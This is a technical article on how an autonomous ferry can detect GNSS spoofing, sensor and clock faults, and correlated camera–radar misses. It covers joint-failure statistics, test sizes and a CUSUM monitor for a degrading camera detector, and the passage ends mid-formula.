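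Ordinary data association may miss this pattern because a 500 m gap is well outside the usual gate. The software needs to shift all the AIS and chart data together and look for the shift that produces the most matches.

A ferry whose position fix is false can still avoid other vessels by camera and radar, but neither measures water depth. An autopilot following the false position could take the ferry into the shallows while the chart display showed it on track.

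### When other ships' positions are wrong too

Interference usually covers an area, so it may also reach the container ship. The UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) explains that affected ships rebroadcast their false positions by AIS, and these appear on other ships' displays.

If interference moves the reported positions of the ferry and the container ship 500 m east, the errors cancel when the ferry's software subtracts one position from the other. AIS then agrees with camera and radar about where the container ship lies relative to the ferry, and these three channels outvote the chart, although the chart is correct. Every buoy and the whole shoreline still appear offset from their charted positions by the same amount. The shoreline is better evidence of the error than the buoys, which can drift. An echo sounder may also show a depth that doesn't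 match the chart. Out of range of land and buoys, comparing the four channels would not reveal the error.

Recorded interference is often easier to recognise. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) examined AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between November 2024 and February 2025. They found 31 zones where several ships' positions went wrong together, with strong evidence of false satellite signals in 22. Some ships appeared to sail in circles or along straight lines, while others off Gaza all appeared beside the same airport in Jordan. If the ferry's receiver also reported that location, AIS would show every affected ship at the ferry's own position.

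These results provide little evidence about smaller errors. Raymaker and colleagues flagged positions on land, speeds above 60 knots and departures of more than 5 km from the predicted track, so they would normally miss a steady 500 m shift. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026) also compares ships with one another, but its method is less sensitive where traffic is sparse or interference affects only one ship.

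### Heading, mounting and clock faults

Software adds the ferry's heading to camera and radar bearings to place objects on the chart. A heading error therefore turns both sensors' results around the ferry by the same angle. With an error of 2 degrees, an object 3 nautical miles (5,556 m) away moves by

5,556 × 2π/180 ≈ 194 m

Camera and radar positions still match each other, and both differ from those in AIS and the chart. But the displacement now grows with distance, from 65 m at one nautical mile to 194 m at three. With a single object in view, the software may not be able to tell a heading error from a position error. A second object on the other side of the ferry helps, because a heading error moves the two in opposite directions.

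A changing heading error can also create false motion. If the compass drifts by one degree in a minute, a buoy 3 nautical miles away appears to move sideways at about 3 knots.

If the mast that carries the camera and radar twists by 2 degrees, their bearings disagree with AIS and the chart, just as they would with a compass error. The difference matters for steering because the sensors still place a boat correctly relative to the bow if the compass is faulty, but a twisted mast puts a boat 2 km away 70 m to one side of its true position. A second, independent compass can separate the two faults. If only the camera's bracket slips, the camera disagrees with the other three channels.

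Wrong settings can have similar effects. *Rosco Poplar*'s AIS unit was set to the antenna location of one GPS receiver but used data from another, which would have put its reported position off by about 12 m even without the antenna fault.

Suppose a clock fault makes the camera and radar time stamps 10 seconds fast, while the ferry's position and the AIS reports carry the right time. At 15 knots the ferry travels 77 m in 10 seconds, so the software places every buoy 77 m too far forward. The error disappears when the ferry stops. Using one clock for all the data avoids such offsets, but every channel then depends on that clock.

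| Fault | AIS ships against camera and radar | Charted buoys against camera and radar |
|---|---|---|
| Own position 500 m out | 500 m, all in one direction | 500 m, all in one direction |
| Own and other ships' positions 500 m out in the same direction | Agree | 500 m, all in one direction |
| Only other ships' positions out | Disagree | Agree |
| Heading or mast 2° out | Turned by 2° | Turned by 2° |
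| Camera and radar clock 10 s fast | Depends on both ships' motion | 77 m at 15 knots, none when stopped |

### Satellite interference in 2025 and 2026

The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea on 10 May 2025. The day before, UK Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), which relays security reports to merchant ships, said that several vessels there had reported hours of GPS interference, according to gCaptain. Raymaker and colleagues found that before the grounding, the ship's AIS track had jumped onto a straight line at the same latitude, to the fifth decimal place, as false tracks from other ships that January.

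The evidence for interference in the area and for false positions in the ship's AIS track is therefore strong, but it is less certain that they caused the grounding. The ship-tracking company Pole Star Global and other analysts attribute the grounding to spoofing, in which false signals make a receiver calculate the wrong position. The shipping company had not publicly confirmed this, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. An AIS track also can't show what the crew saw on radar or through the windows.

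Raymaker and colleagues found sustained interference in the Strait of Hormuz more than a year before the 2026 Iran war. A UKMTO advisory of 18 May 2025, which the ship insurer Steamship Mutual reproduced, reported several hours of disruption to chart displays, radar target tracking, AIS and distress radio equipment, all of which used satellite positions.

As the war began, UKMTO (2026) warned ships of possible disruption to AIS and other navigation systems. On 10 March JMIC (2026), a naval information centre, reported that significant interference was continuing across the strait. The Texas laboratory estimated that about 1,000 ships in the Persian Gulf and the Gulf of Oman were affected. In May, tracking data showed about 120 ships in a circle inland from Abu Dhabi, apparently travelling at nearly 50 knots but staying in the same place, according to Insurance Journal's *Ships' Signals Go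 Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026). Such records show that the positions were false, but don't link the interference to a particular accident.

False AIS reports can come from attackers as well as from ships with bad receivers. According to BIMCO's *Industry Guidance on the Safe Management of Vessel Transit* (2026), attackers have placed fake AIS ships near a vessel's course to make the vessel turn or change speed. The guidance tells crews to prioritize visual and radar observations.

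GPS interference also occurs far from war zones. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes an hour of disruption near Long Beach on 29 January 2026. At least seven ships' AIS positions jumped, and one ship's AIS stopped for nearly an hour. The local harbour safety committee recorded a GPS test as the likely cause. All the affected ships reached port safely.

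The ferry *Marco Polo* ran aground twice off Sweden in October 2023 after losing its GPS signal, and spilled heavy fuel oil. In SHK's *MARCO POLO* (2025), Sweden's official accident investigators blamed inadequate procedures for navigating safely after losing GPS, and found that the bridge crew had relied on a single navigation method. They did not list deliberate interference among the causes.

### Positioning without satellites

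Radar can supply a position if there is land within range. The Danish researchers behind *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation* tried out possible positions and headings for their ship, and for each one placed the radar's shoreline echoes on the chart. Each echo gets a score:

p_hit × N(D) + p_random / ρ_max

D is the echo's distance from the nearest charted shoreline, and N is a bell curve that is highest at zero. The constants p_hit and p_random set the weights for shoreline echoes and clutter, and ρ_max is the radar's maximum range. The software multiplies the scores and chooses the position and heading with the highest product. The second term keeps one false echo from ruining an otherwise good match.

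In sea trials in Denmark, the resulting positions differed from GNSS with a standard deviation of 61 m. Adding charted buoys reduced this to 21 m, but many stretches had no suitable buoys. The researchers then simulated a GNSS error growing by 20 m a minute. In one example, their two statistical detectors, using the shoreline alone, took 5.8 and 9 minutes to detect the error, when the GNSS position was off by 116 m and 180 m respectively. That may be too late in a narrow channel. Accuracy may also be worse on open coasts. *Evaluation and Optimization of Positional Accuracy for Maritime Positioning Systems* (Nalcaci, Mehmeti and colleagues, 2024) reports errors of mostly up to 5 m along shorelines and rivers but up to 50 m on open coasts for its radar-based method.

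A camera can use charted lighthouses in a similar way. Bearings to two lighthouses and a compass heading give a position. With three well-placed lighthouses, the angles between them are enough without a compass. A bearing error of 0.17 degrees amounts to only 6 m at 2 km, but the method fails in fog.

Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, so software can update a known position without outside signals, but the error in the calculated position grows quickly. A constant acceleration error of 0.001 m/s² produces a position error of 1.8 m after one minute and 180 m after ten. If the software keeps correcting the inertial position from GNSS, a slowly changing GNSS error can enter the inertial position too.

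After the near miss, technicians installed new GPS units on *Rosco Poplar* and rewired the bridge so that different instruments could use different receivers. This protects against a bad antenna or cable, but interference can affect every receiver on board. Receivers that use several satellite systems may help, although the May 2025 advisory said the affected equipment used sources including GPS, Galileo and GLONASS.

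| Countermeasure | Dependency it removes | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Separately wired GNSS receivers | One receiver, antenna or cable | Satellite signals |
| Gyrocompass instead of satellite compass | Satellites, for heading | A working gyrocompass |
| Radar landmarks | Satellites for position, compass for heading | Radar, chart, nearby land |
| Camera landmarks | Satellites for position, and the compass if three are visible | Camera, chart, good visibility |
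| Inertial sensors | Satellites, for a few minutes | A correct starting position |

None of these removes a shared clock, network or power supply, which need their own backups.

Radar landmarks also create a new dependency, because radar echoes fitted to the chart will agree with it partly as a result of the fitting, just as a camera tuned to match the radar will partly agree with the radar because of the tuning. A designer can limit this by using the shoreline to find the position and keeping the buoys for testing the sensors. Even then, a twisted radar mount would cause an error in the estimated heading but leave the radar's buoy echoes in the right places on the chart, so the ferry should still compare that heading with a gyrocompass.

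## Estimating how often all channels miss the same object

Heavy rain or a low hull is most dangerous when it makes every channel miss the same vessel. To know how much radar adds to the camera, a builder has to estimate how often such joint misses happen, which can't be calculated from the two sensors' separate miss rates alone. Only the camera and the radar can detect the motorboat, so a joint miss in its case means that both missed it.

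### Encounters and video frames

The joint-miss probability per encounter is the chance that, when a vessel comes close enough to matter, no channel that covers it produces a usable track in time. The builder must define "in time". If the ferry needs 60 seconds to assess a boat and turn away, it must have a track of a boat closing at 30 knots by the time the boat is about 930 m away. If both sensors first detect that boat at 500 m, the encounter counts as a joint miss.

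One vessel passing the ferry once is one encounter, however many images the camera takes of it. At ten frames a second, the camera takes about 1,300 images of a boat that closes from 2 km at 30 knots. A morning with 24 such boats yields about 31,200 images but only 24 encounters.

Frames of the same boat are not independent trials, because the same fog or gap in the training images affects all of them. If every pair of frames has a correlation of r, n frames give an estimate of the average miss rate about as precise as one from n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent frames. With r = 0.5, the 1,300 images are equivalent to about two independent ones.

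*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) assumes that little correlation remains between frames of road video once the car has driven ten metres. That spacing is much too short at sea, because a ferry at 15 knots covers ten metres in 1.3 seconds, and the boat being observed, the light and the sea behind it hardly change in that time. Separate encounters can also be correlated, for example when ten boats are seen in the same squall. A trial report should therefore give the number of days and different boats as well as the number of encounters.

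### A joint rate almost ten times the product

Suppose the ferry's camera misses 5% of the vessels it encounters and the radar misses 2%. If the misses were independent, both would miss 0.1% of vessels (0.05 × 0.02). Now suppose 5% of encounters happen in bad conditions, such as heavy rain with a rough sea.

| Conditions | Share of encounters | Camera misses | Radar misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
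| Good | 95% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Bad | 5% | 62% | 30.5% | 18.9% |
| All | 100% | 5% | 2% | 0.96% |

The average miss rates are still 5% for the camera and 2% for the radar, and within each condition the sensors miss vessels independently. But the joint rate is 0.05 × 18.9% + 0.95 × 0.01%, or about 0.96%, almost ten times the first estimate. About 99% of the joint misses happen in the bad conditions. Adding radar makes the ferry about five times less likely to miss a vessel than with the camera alone, whereas the first estimate implied fifty times.

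The usual measure of such dependence is the correlation between the two kinds of miss:

ρ = (P_both − P_C P_R) / √(P_C(1 − P_C) P_R(1 − P_R))

P_C and P_R are the miss rates of the camera and the radar. Here ρ is 0.00855/0.0305, or 0.28. That is a little under half of the maximum possible with these miss rates, 0.62, which ρ would reach if the camera missed every vessel that the radar missed.

Much smaller correlations still matter when each channel rarely misses a vessel. For two channels with the same low miss rate p and a correlation ρ between their misses, Gottschalk and colleagues give the joint miss rate as roughly ρp + p². If each channel misses one vessel in a thousand and the misses are independent, both will miss the same vessel in one encounter per million. A correlation of 0.01 raises that to eleven per million.

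### Why varying difficulty raises the joint rate

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) derived the general result for computer programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They considered several teams that write programs for the same task without communicating. Let θ(x) be the probability that input x causes a failure in a program picked at random from all those the teams might write.

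For any given input, two separately written programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that occur in use gives

P_both = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E stands for the average. The last step rearranges the definition of variance. Variance is never negative, so the joint failure rate is at least the square of the average failure rate. The two are equal only if every input is equally hard.

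Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails in 26% of throws, not 25%. The problem remains when failures are rare, because the variance depends on how unevenly the failures are spread. In one of their hypothetical cases, programs failed on average twice in 10,000 runs. A majority vote needed 17 programs to fail less than once in a billion runs, not the five given by the independence formula.

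By the same calculation, a second camera detector might add little to the ferry. Suppose another team trains one that also misses 2% of vessels in good conditions and 62% in bad. Each detector misses 5% on average, so if their misses were independent, both would miss 0.25% of vessels. The variance of θ adds 1.71 percentage points, so both miss 1.96%.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the joint rate becomes

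P_both = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

In the ferry example, x can stand for the conditions of an encounter, A for the camera and B for the radar. The covariance is 0.05 × 0.95 × (0.62 − 0.02) × (0.305 − 0.005), or 0.00855. Adding 0.001, the joint rate if the misses were independent, gives the table's joint rate of 0.00955.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose the bad 5% of encounters happen in low sun instead of rain. The camera still misses 62% of the vessels in those encounters, but the radar misses only 0.5% of them and about 2.1% of the rest. The average miss rates stay at 5% for the camera and 2% for the radar, but the rate at which both miss the same vessel drops to about 0.055%, roughly half the rate expected under independence.

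Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They also warned that sensors working on different principles may share fewer physical failures, but this doesn't make design errors in the processing independent. For example, a camera tracker and a radar tracker might both discard brief detections and so both lose a boat that keeps disappearing behind waves.

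Diversity can still be worth having when failures are dependent. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran each on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, systems that took a majority vote among three versions were on average ten times as reliable as single versions, although some were less reliable than the best single versions. The models likewise describe averages, so the joint-miss rate of a particular ferry has to be measured.

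### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers often use a simpler model of common-cause failures. They split a component's failure rate, λ, into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a part shared with similar components, βλ. With β = 0.1, one failure in ten has a common cause.

Field data suggest that engineers have set β too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015). They suggest values between 11% and 20%, depending on the type of equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in an industry handbook. The number of common-cause failures also differed greatly between installations.

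These values don't apply to the ferry because they describe groups of similar equipment, such as gas detectors, that broke down or stopped responding. A camera detector that misses a kayak is still working, and the miss leaves no maintenance record. The model also uses a single β for both sensors, but in the example joint misses make up 19% of the camera's misses and 48% of the radar's.

β also varies with the weather. In good conditions, the radar misses 0.5% of the vessels that the camera misses, but in bad conditions it misses 30.5% of them. A β measured in summer trials would therefore be far too low for winter.

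In its basic form, the model also assumes that a common cause disables every component at once. Under that assumption, adding a thermal camera or an S-band radar would not reduce the common-cause rate, even if the new sensor worked well in rain. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology* (2024) calls the beta-factor model the most widely used, but also describes the alpha-factor model, which uses separate fractions for failures of two, three or more components. The alpha-factor model would suit a ferry with several sensors better, but the builder would need data on each combination.

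### Measurements from roads and at sea

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, counted joint misses directly. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same road scenes and recorded which of them found each labelled object. The table is calculated from their results for 187,544 objects.

| Distance | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
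|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

The overall correlation is 0.40. Distance explains part of it, because both detectors do worse on distant objects. But even within each distance band, both miss the same object more often than independence predicts, so the objects must differ in other ways that affect both sensors. Object type is one such difference, since both detectors missed 46% of bicycles but only 23% of cars.

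The miss rates are so high partly because Cao and colleagues counted a detection only if its box, seen from above, overlapped the labelled box enough. If a camera detected a car but misjudged its distance, that could count as a miss. They also counted each object again in every frame. The study shows that two sensors that work on different physical principles can have strongly correlated misses, but its figures are weak evidence of how often a ferry's camera and marine radar would both miss an object over a whole encounter.

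Gottschalk and colleagues measured how strongly errors correlate between neural networks that classify small images. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.74 for two networks given the same pictures. Using separate training data lowered it most, from 0.71 to 0.58 for handwritten letters, while using a different network design barely changed it. This supports keeping the camera's training data separate from the data used to develop the other channels.

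When five networks received views of three-dimensional digits from different angles, their average correlation was about 0.24. A training penalty for shared errors could lower the correlation further, but strong penalties made the individual networks less accurate. These were toy problems, and different views of a digit are much more alike than a photograph and a radar echo.

No published maritime trial appears to report a joint-miss rate per encounter. Liu and colleagues' NavEYE paper notes that even studies combining camera, AIS and radar remain limited. The Autoferry benchmark would be a good place to start, because anyone could use it to count how often all the sensors missed a target. But its staged recordings contain few separate encounters, so the result would be a rough first estimate.

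### Vessels that nobody detected

At sea, a ferry's own records contain no joint misses. If neither the camera nor the radar reported a boat, the log looks the same as it would for empty water. Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, seems to offer a way around this. An ecologist marks the animals caught on one day, catches a new sample later, and estimates the population from the share of the new sample that already has marks. For the ferry, the estimated number of vessels is

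N = camera count × radar count / number detected by both

In 1,000 encounters from the worked example, the camera detects 950 vessels, the radar detects 980, and both detect about 939.5. The formula gives an estimated total of 990.9 vessels. At least one sensor detects 990.4 vessels, so the estimate implies about 0.5 joint misses, when the actual number is about 9.6.

The method assumes that the camera is equally likely to detect a vessel whether or not the radar has detected it. When both sensors tend to detect the same easily detected vessels, their large overlap makes it look as if they have found nearly everything. The road data show the same bias. For the results from Cao and colleagues, the formula gives an estimate of 5.1% for the share of objects that both detectors missed, but the actual share was 31.2%.

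Sorting the encounters by weather improves the estimate. In the 50 bad-weather encounters, the camera detects 19 vessels, the radar 34.75 and both 13.2, and the formula correctly gives a total of 50. This works only because the example has two conditions and the misses are independent within each. On a real ferry, encounters in heavy rain also differ in vessel size, hull material and wave height, so the misses may still be correlated. Five passing plastic kayaks that neither sensor can detect would change none of the counts, so the estimate would not include them.

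Failed matches cause errors in the other direction. If the software fails to pair 5% of the vessels that both sensors detected, each is counted as one camera-only and one radar-only vessel. In the example, the formula then gives 5.6 joint misses, which is closer to the truth only because the two errors partly cancel.

Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018) describe a more complete method for cars in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*. It treats the presence of an object as an unknown and finds the detection and false-alarm rates that best explain how often each combination of sensors reports something, so nobody has to label the recordings. Berk and colleagues stress that the estimates are correct only if the model adequately describes the dependence between the sensors.

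This condition is hard to meet because the sensors' reports provide too few figures to estimate every unknown. For each patch of water, two sensors can give four results: both report an object, only the camera does, only the radar does, or neither does. The shares of these results add up to 100%, so only three are independent. But there are five unknowns: how often an object is present, and the detection rate and false-alarm rate of each sensor. Three sensors give seven independent shares for seven unknowns, with none left over to estimate a correlation. The builder has to take an assumption about the correlation from elsewhere.

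In *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (2023), Kryda, Qiu and colleagues tried such a method on recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars. Some of their estimates came close to the true sensor reliabilities, but the results were not robust to changes in the method's settings. Without a reference, a builder couldn't tell which settings gave accurate estimates.

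### How many encounters a test needs

If the true joint-miss rate is p, the chance of N independent encounters without a joint miss is (1 − p)^N. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, a tester needs this chance to be no more than 5%, which gives

N ≥ −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

About 30,000 encounters without a joint miss are needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the joint miss rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one joint miss occurs, the number rises to about 47,000. A ferry that meets 20 small craft a day would need more than four years to collect 30,000 encounters.

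The encounters also have to include bad weather in its usual proportion. A sample of 1,000 encounters in good conditions alone has a 90% chance of containing no joint miss. The tester would then conclude that the rate is below 0.3%, which is about a third of the true rate over the whole year.

Testing each channel separately requires far fewer encounters, but it relies on misses being independent. If they are, the builder can show that the joint miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 by showing that each channel misses fewer than 1 in 100. This takes about 370 encounters per channel, according to Gottschalk and colleagues' formula. But if misses have a correlation of 0.28, two channels that each miss 1% would have a joint miss rate of about 0.29%, 29 times the target.

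The builder could try to prove that the correlation is low enough, but Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that this takes about as much data as testing the joint rate directly. In this case, showing that the correlation is below 0.01 would take about 27,000 encounters, even if the true correlation were zero.

Berk and colleagues calculated how much independent sensor errors would reduce the testing needed for a car that requires at least two of its three sensors to confirm an object. Their hypothetical target was one dangerous error in a billion hours, which would take about two billion hours of testing to demonstrate directly. If the errors are independent, each sensor could make about 1.5 errors in 1,000 hours and the car would still meet the target, so a test on the order of 1,000 hours would be enough.

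They expect only weak dependence between radar, camera and lidar, but they offer no measurements and call for more research. By their formula, a correlation of 0.01 would cut the permitted error rate for each sensor to about 3 in 100 million hours. The calculation also assumes that errors last half a second. If they lasted 30 seconds, which is more realistic for a boat hidden by rain, errors in different sensors would overlap more often, and each sensor could make only about 2 errors in 10,000 hours, even if the sensors were fully independent.

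### Test boats, stratified trials and importance sampling

Test boats with GPS loggers solve the problem of vessels that nobody detected, because the logger records where the boat was whether or not any sensor found it. Measuring the 18.9% joint miss rate in bad conditions to within five percentage points takes about 240 encounters, or 40 hours at six passes an hour. The builder should spread those hours over many days so that one shower doesn't skew the result. The figure applies only to boats like those in the trial.

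A stratified trial makes better use of such passes. The tester measures the joint rate separately in each condition and weights the results by how often each condition occurs on the route. In the example, 1,000 ordinary encounters include only about 50 in bad conditions and give a standard error of 0.31 percentage points for the overall rate. With 500 encounters in each condition, the standard error falls to 0.10 points. Matching that precision would take about 10,000 ordinary encounters.

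The result depends on the weather statistics. If bad conditions make up 10% of encounters instead of 5%, the joint rate doubles to 1.9%, even with the same sensors. The tester also has to know which conditions matter. Berk and colleagues list this requirement as a drawback of a similar method for test tracks, along with the method's limited ability to handle combinations of factors.

Stratifying also does not help much with proving a very low rate. In the example, 500 encounters in good conditions without a joint miss show only that the rate in those conditions is below 0.6%. Since most voyages take place in good conditions, the builder would still need tens of thousands of encounters in them to support a figure of 1 in 10,000.

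Simulation can estimate how often all channels miss the same object, and importance sampling reduces the number of simulated encounters needed. The tester generates difficult encounters more often than they occur in reality, then weights each joint miss by the ratio of the encounter's real frequency to its frequency in the test. If bad conditions occur in 5% of real encounters but half of simulated ones, a joint miss in bad conditions counts as 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, and one in good conditions counts as 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. Wave height, rainfall and boat size can all vary continuously, so the tester doesn't have to sort encounters into a few groups. However, the estimate leaves out joint misses in situations that the simulator never produces.

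Fault injection adds artificial faults to real recordings, so testers do not have to simulate the whole scene. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) provides 94 fault-injection routines: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for the short-range radars used in cars. Testers can use such routines to measure what happens when two sensors degrade at once, but not how often that happens at sea.

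To estimate how often the camera and radar both miss an object, a simulation must expose them to the same rain, waves and boat in each encounter. If the tester samples rain separately for the camera and the radar, the simulation will produce independent misses, no matter how many encounters it runs.

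## Using disagreement to detect a failing camera detector at sea

Trials measure how well a camera detector works on the day of the trial. Later, salt can dry on the lens, a bracket can slip, or a software update can make the network worse at finding some boats. The ferry can look for such changes during a voyage with a consistency check, which tests whether the channels' outputs agree.

Arbitration uses a disagreement to decide what to believe about one object, while monitoring uses many disagreements to decide whether a channel is healthy. If the radar tracks a motorboat that the camera hasn't marked, the arbitration system must determine within seconds whether to steer around it. That one miss is only weak evidence that the camera detector is failing, because healthy detectors miss boats too. Misses of four different vessels are much stronger evidence, even if all four have already passed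 safely.

The detector's own confidence scores can't replace a comparison with radar and AIS. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, warns that a network can be wrong with high confidence. A boat that the detector misses may also have no score. *TRIM* (2026), a study of monitors for cars, lists comparison between sensors as one of several methods but notes that extra sensors just for monitoring aren't always worth their cost. A ferry already carries radar and AIS, so it mainly needs software to compare them with the camera detector.

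### Building the monitor

The software first lists objects that the camera should detect: confirmed radar tracks, ships reporting by AIS, and charted buoys. Each must be in the camera's view, within a set distance, and not behind land or another ship. The list must be made without using camera detections. If those detections can start tracks, the list will include objects because the camera detected them, and the camera's measured miss rate will be too low. The best entries have two references, such as a radar track that matches an AIS report, because a radar track alone may be a wave echo, which the camera should not detect.

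*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) compares a camera detector with a lidar detector on a car. The comparison counts only objects inside a zone that grows with the car's speed and braking distance, so distant mismatches don't trigger alerts. A ferry's monitor should count objects farther away, because a ship that the camera detector misses at 1.5 km can reveal a fault before a motorboat comes close.

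Next, the software predicts how likely a healthy detector is to find each object. Cao and colleagues built such a model for roads. It uses distance, direction and the density of lidar points to predict how often the camera and the lidar should each find an object in a given patch around the car. Detection also depends on the type of object. In their data, 16.8% of traffic cones were found only by the camera, compared with 2.9% of trucks. A ferry builder would measure these rates in trials, by vessel size, distance, light and visibility.

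The visibility figure should come from an instrument separate from the camera. If the software estimates visibility from the camera image, a fogged lens looks like fog. The software then allows for more missed detections and fails to flag the fault.

The software then records a hit or a miss for each "look", meaning one chance for the detector to find one listed object. If it can't make a fair comparison, it records nothing. Similarly, *AutoAgent0* (2026), a driving system that collects camera–lidar disagreements over a sliding time window, doesn't count invalid lidar data as evidence that an object is absent.

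### A sequential test

Suppose a healthy detector misses 10% of looks and a failing one misses 80%. The monitor keeps a score S, which starts at zero, and after each look it calculates

S = max(0, S + w)

The weight w is the logarithm of how much more likely the result is from a failing detector than from a healthy one:

miss: w = ln(0.8/0.1) = ln 8 ≈ 2.1

hit: w = ln(0.2/0.9) ≈ −1.5

With an alert threshold of 6.9, which is about ln 1,000, three misses in a row bring the score to 6.2 and a fourth raises the alert. Misses can still raise the alert with hits in between. For example, the sequence miss, miss, hit, miss, hit, miss, miss ends at 7.4. Because the score can't fall below zero, a month of good results doesn't delay detection of a new fault.

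Statisticians call this a CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes its use for hospitals, where each patient's outcome takes the place of a look. Some patients are at greater risk than others, so a risk-adjusted version gives each one a separate expected failure rate. The ferry can do the same for objects. In the example, failure multiplies the odds of a miss by 36. Applying that factor to easier and harder objects gives these weights:

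| Object | Healthy detector misses | Failing detector misses | A miss adds | A hit subtracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large ship nearby | 1% | 27% | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Typical object | 10% | 80% | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Small boat far away | 50% | 97% | 0.7 | 2.9 |

A large ship missed by the camera detector is strong evidence of a fault, and three such misses in a row raise the alert. Missing a distant motorboat is only weak evidence of a fault, but detecting one is good evidence that the detector works.

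For typical objects, the average number of independent looks before an alert depends on the detector's actual miss rate:

| Actual miss rate | Average looks before an alert |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 6,000 |
| 20% | About 330 |
| 30% | About 70 |
| 50% | About 15 |
| 80% | About 6 |

If traffic provides one look every two minutes, the monitor takes about 12 minutes on average to detect the failing detector and gives a false alert about once every 200 hours of sailing. A motorboat closing at 30 knots covers six nautical miles in that time, so the monitor can't protect the ferry from the first boat the camera misses after a sudden fault. Arbitration still has to handle that boat.

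### Dependent looks and wrong expected rates

The figure of 6,000 looks is correct only if the looks are independent and the expected miss rate is right. Suppose the software takes four looks at every vessel, and a healthy detector misses one vessel in ten on all four looks. Its miss rate is still 10%, but each missed vessel is now enough to raise an alert, so false alerts come once every ten vessels, or every 40 looks.

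Nguyen, Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Shewhart-RZ Control Chart*, warn of the same problem in industrial quality control, where dependence between successive measurements increases false alarms unless the model allows for it. The simplest remedy on a ferry is to count only one look per vessel, but the threshold could also be set from recordings that preserve the dependence. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) resamples whole blocks of consecutive data and adjusts the threshold until false alerts are as rare as intended. A ferry builder could set the threshold the same way by resampling whole crossings.

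A wrong expected miss rate can do as much damage. If haze raises a healthy detector's miss rate to 30% while the monitor is still set for 10%, false alerts come every 70 looks instead of every 6,000. Setting the expected rate too high hides faults. If the monitor is set for 50%, it uses the weights for the distant small boat. A detector that misses 80% of looks then lowers the score by an average of 0.05 per look, so the monitor may not raise an alert for a very long time.

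If the expected detection rate for fog is correct, the absence of alerts means only that the camera is working as well as a healthy camera can in that fog, and even a healthy camera may perform very badly. The ferry's speed should therefore depend on the expected detection rate as well as on the alerts.

### Finding the channel at fault

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a fault in either sensor can make the camera and radar disagree. The paper proposes predicting the current scene from earlier ones and the vehicle's own movement. If the camera's output differs from the prediction and the radar's doesn't, the camera is more likely to be the faulty sensor. A fault that was present from the start could affect the prediction too.

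A ferry can also compare the camera with each reference separately. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) formalises this idea as a diagnostic graph, which links each test to the parts of the system it involves and uses the pattern of failed tests to identify the faulty part. For the ferry, the main patterns are:

| Camera against radar | Camera against AIS and chart | Radar against AIS and chart | Likely fault |
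|---|---|---|---|
| Disagrees | Disagrees | Agrees | Camera |
| Disagrees | Agrees | Disagrees | Radar |
| Agrees | Disagrees | Disagrees | Own position, heading or time |

In the first row, the software should also check whether the boxes are missing or displaced. Displaced boxes suggest a slipped bracket or a timing error, which retraining the network would not fix.

The monitor can also check for false detections. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) takes the position, size and heading that a network predicts for a car, calculates the radar echoes such a car should produce, and measures how far the real echoes differ from them. On the ferry, a missing radar echo would be highly suspicious for a box labelled "container ship" but normal for one labelled "kayak".

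### Danish work on change detection

Researchers at the Technical University of Denmark built a monitor for satellite position, using the method described earlier that locates the ship by matching radar echoes to the charted shoreline. About every five seconds, the software in *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection* calculates the distance r between the GNSS position and the radar position. It then tests whether the pattern of these distances has changed:

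g = Σ ln [p_test(r) / p_reference(r)]

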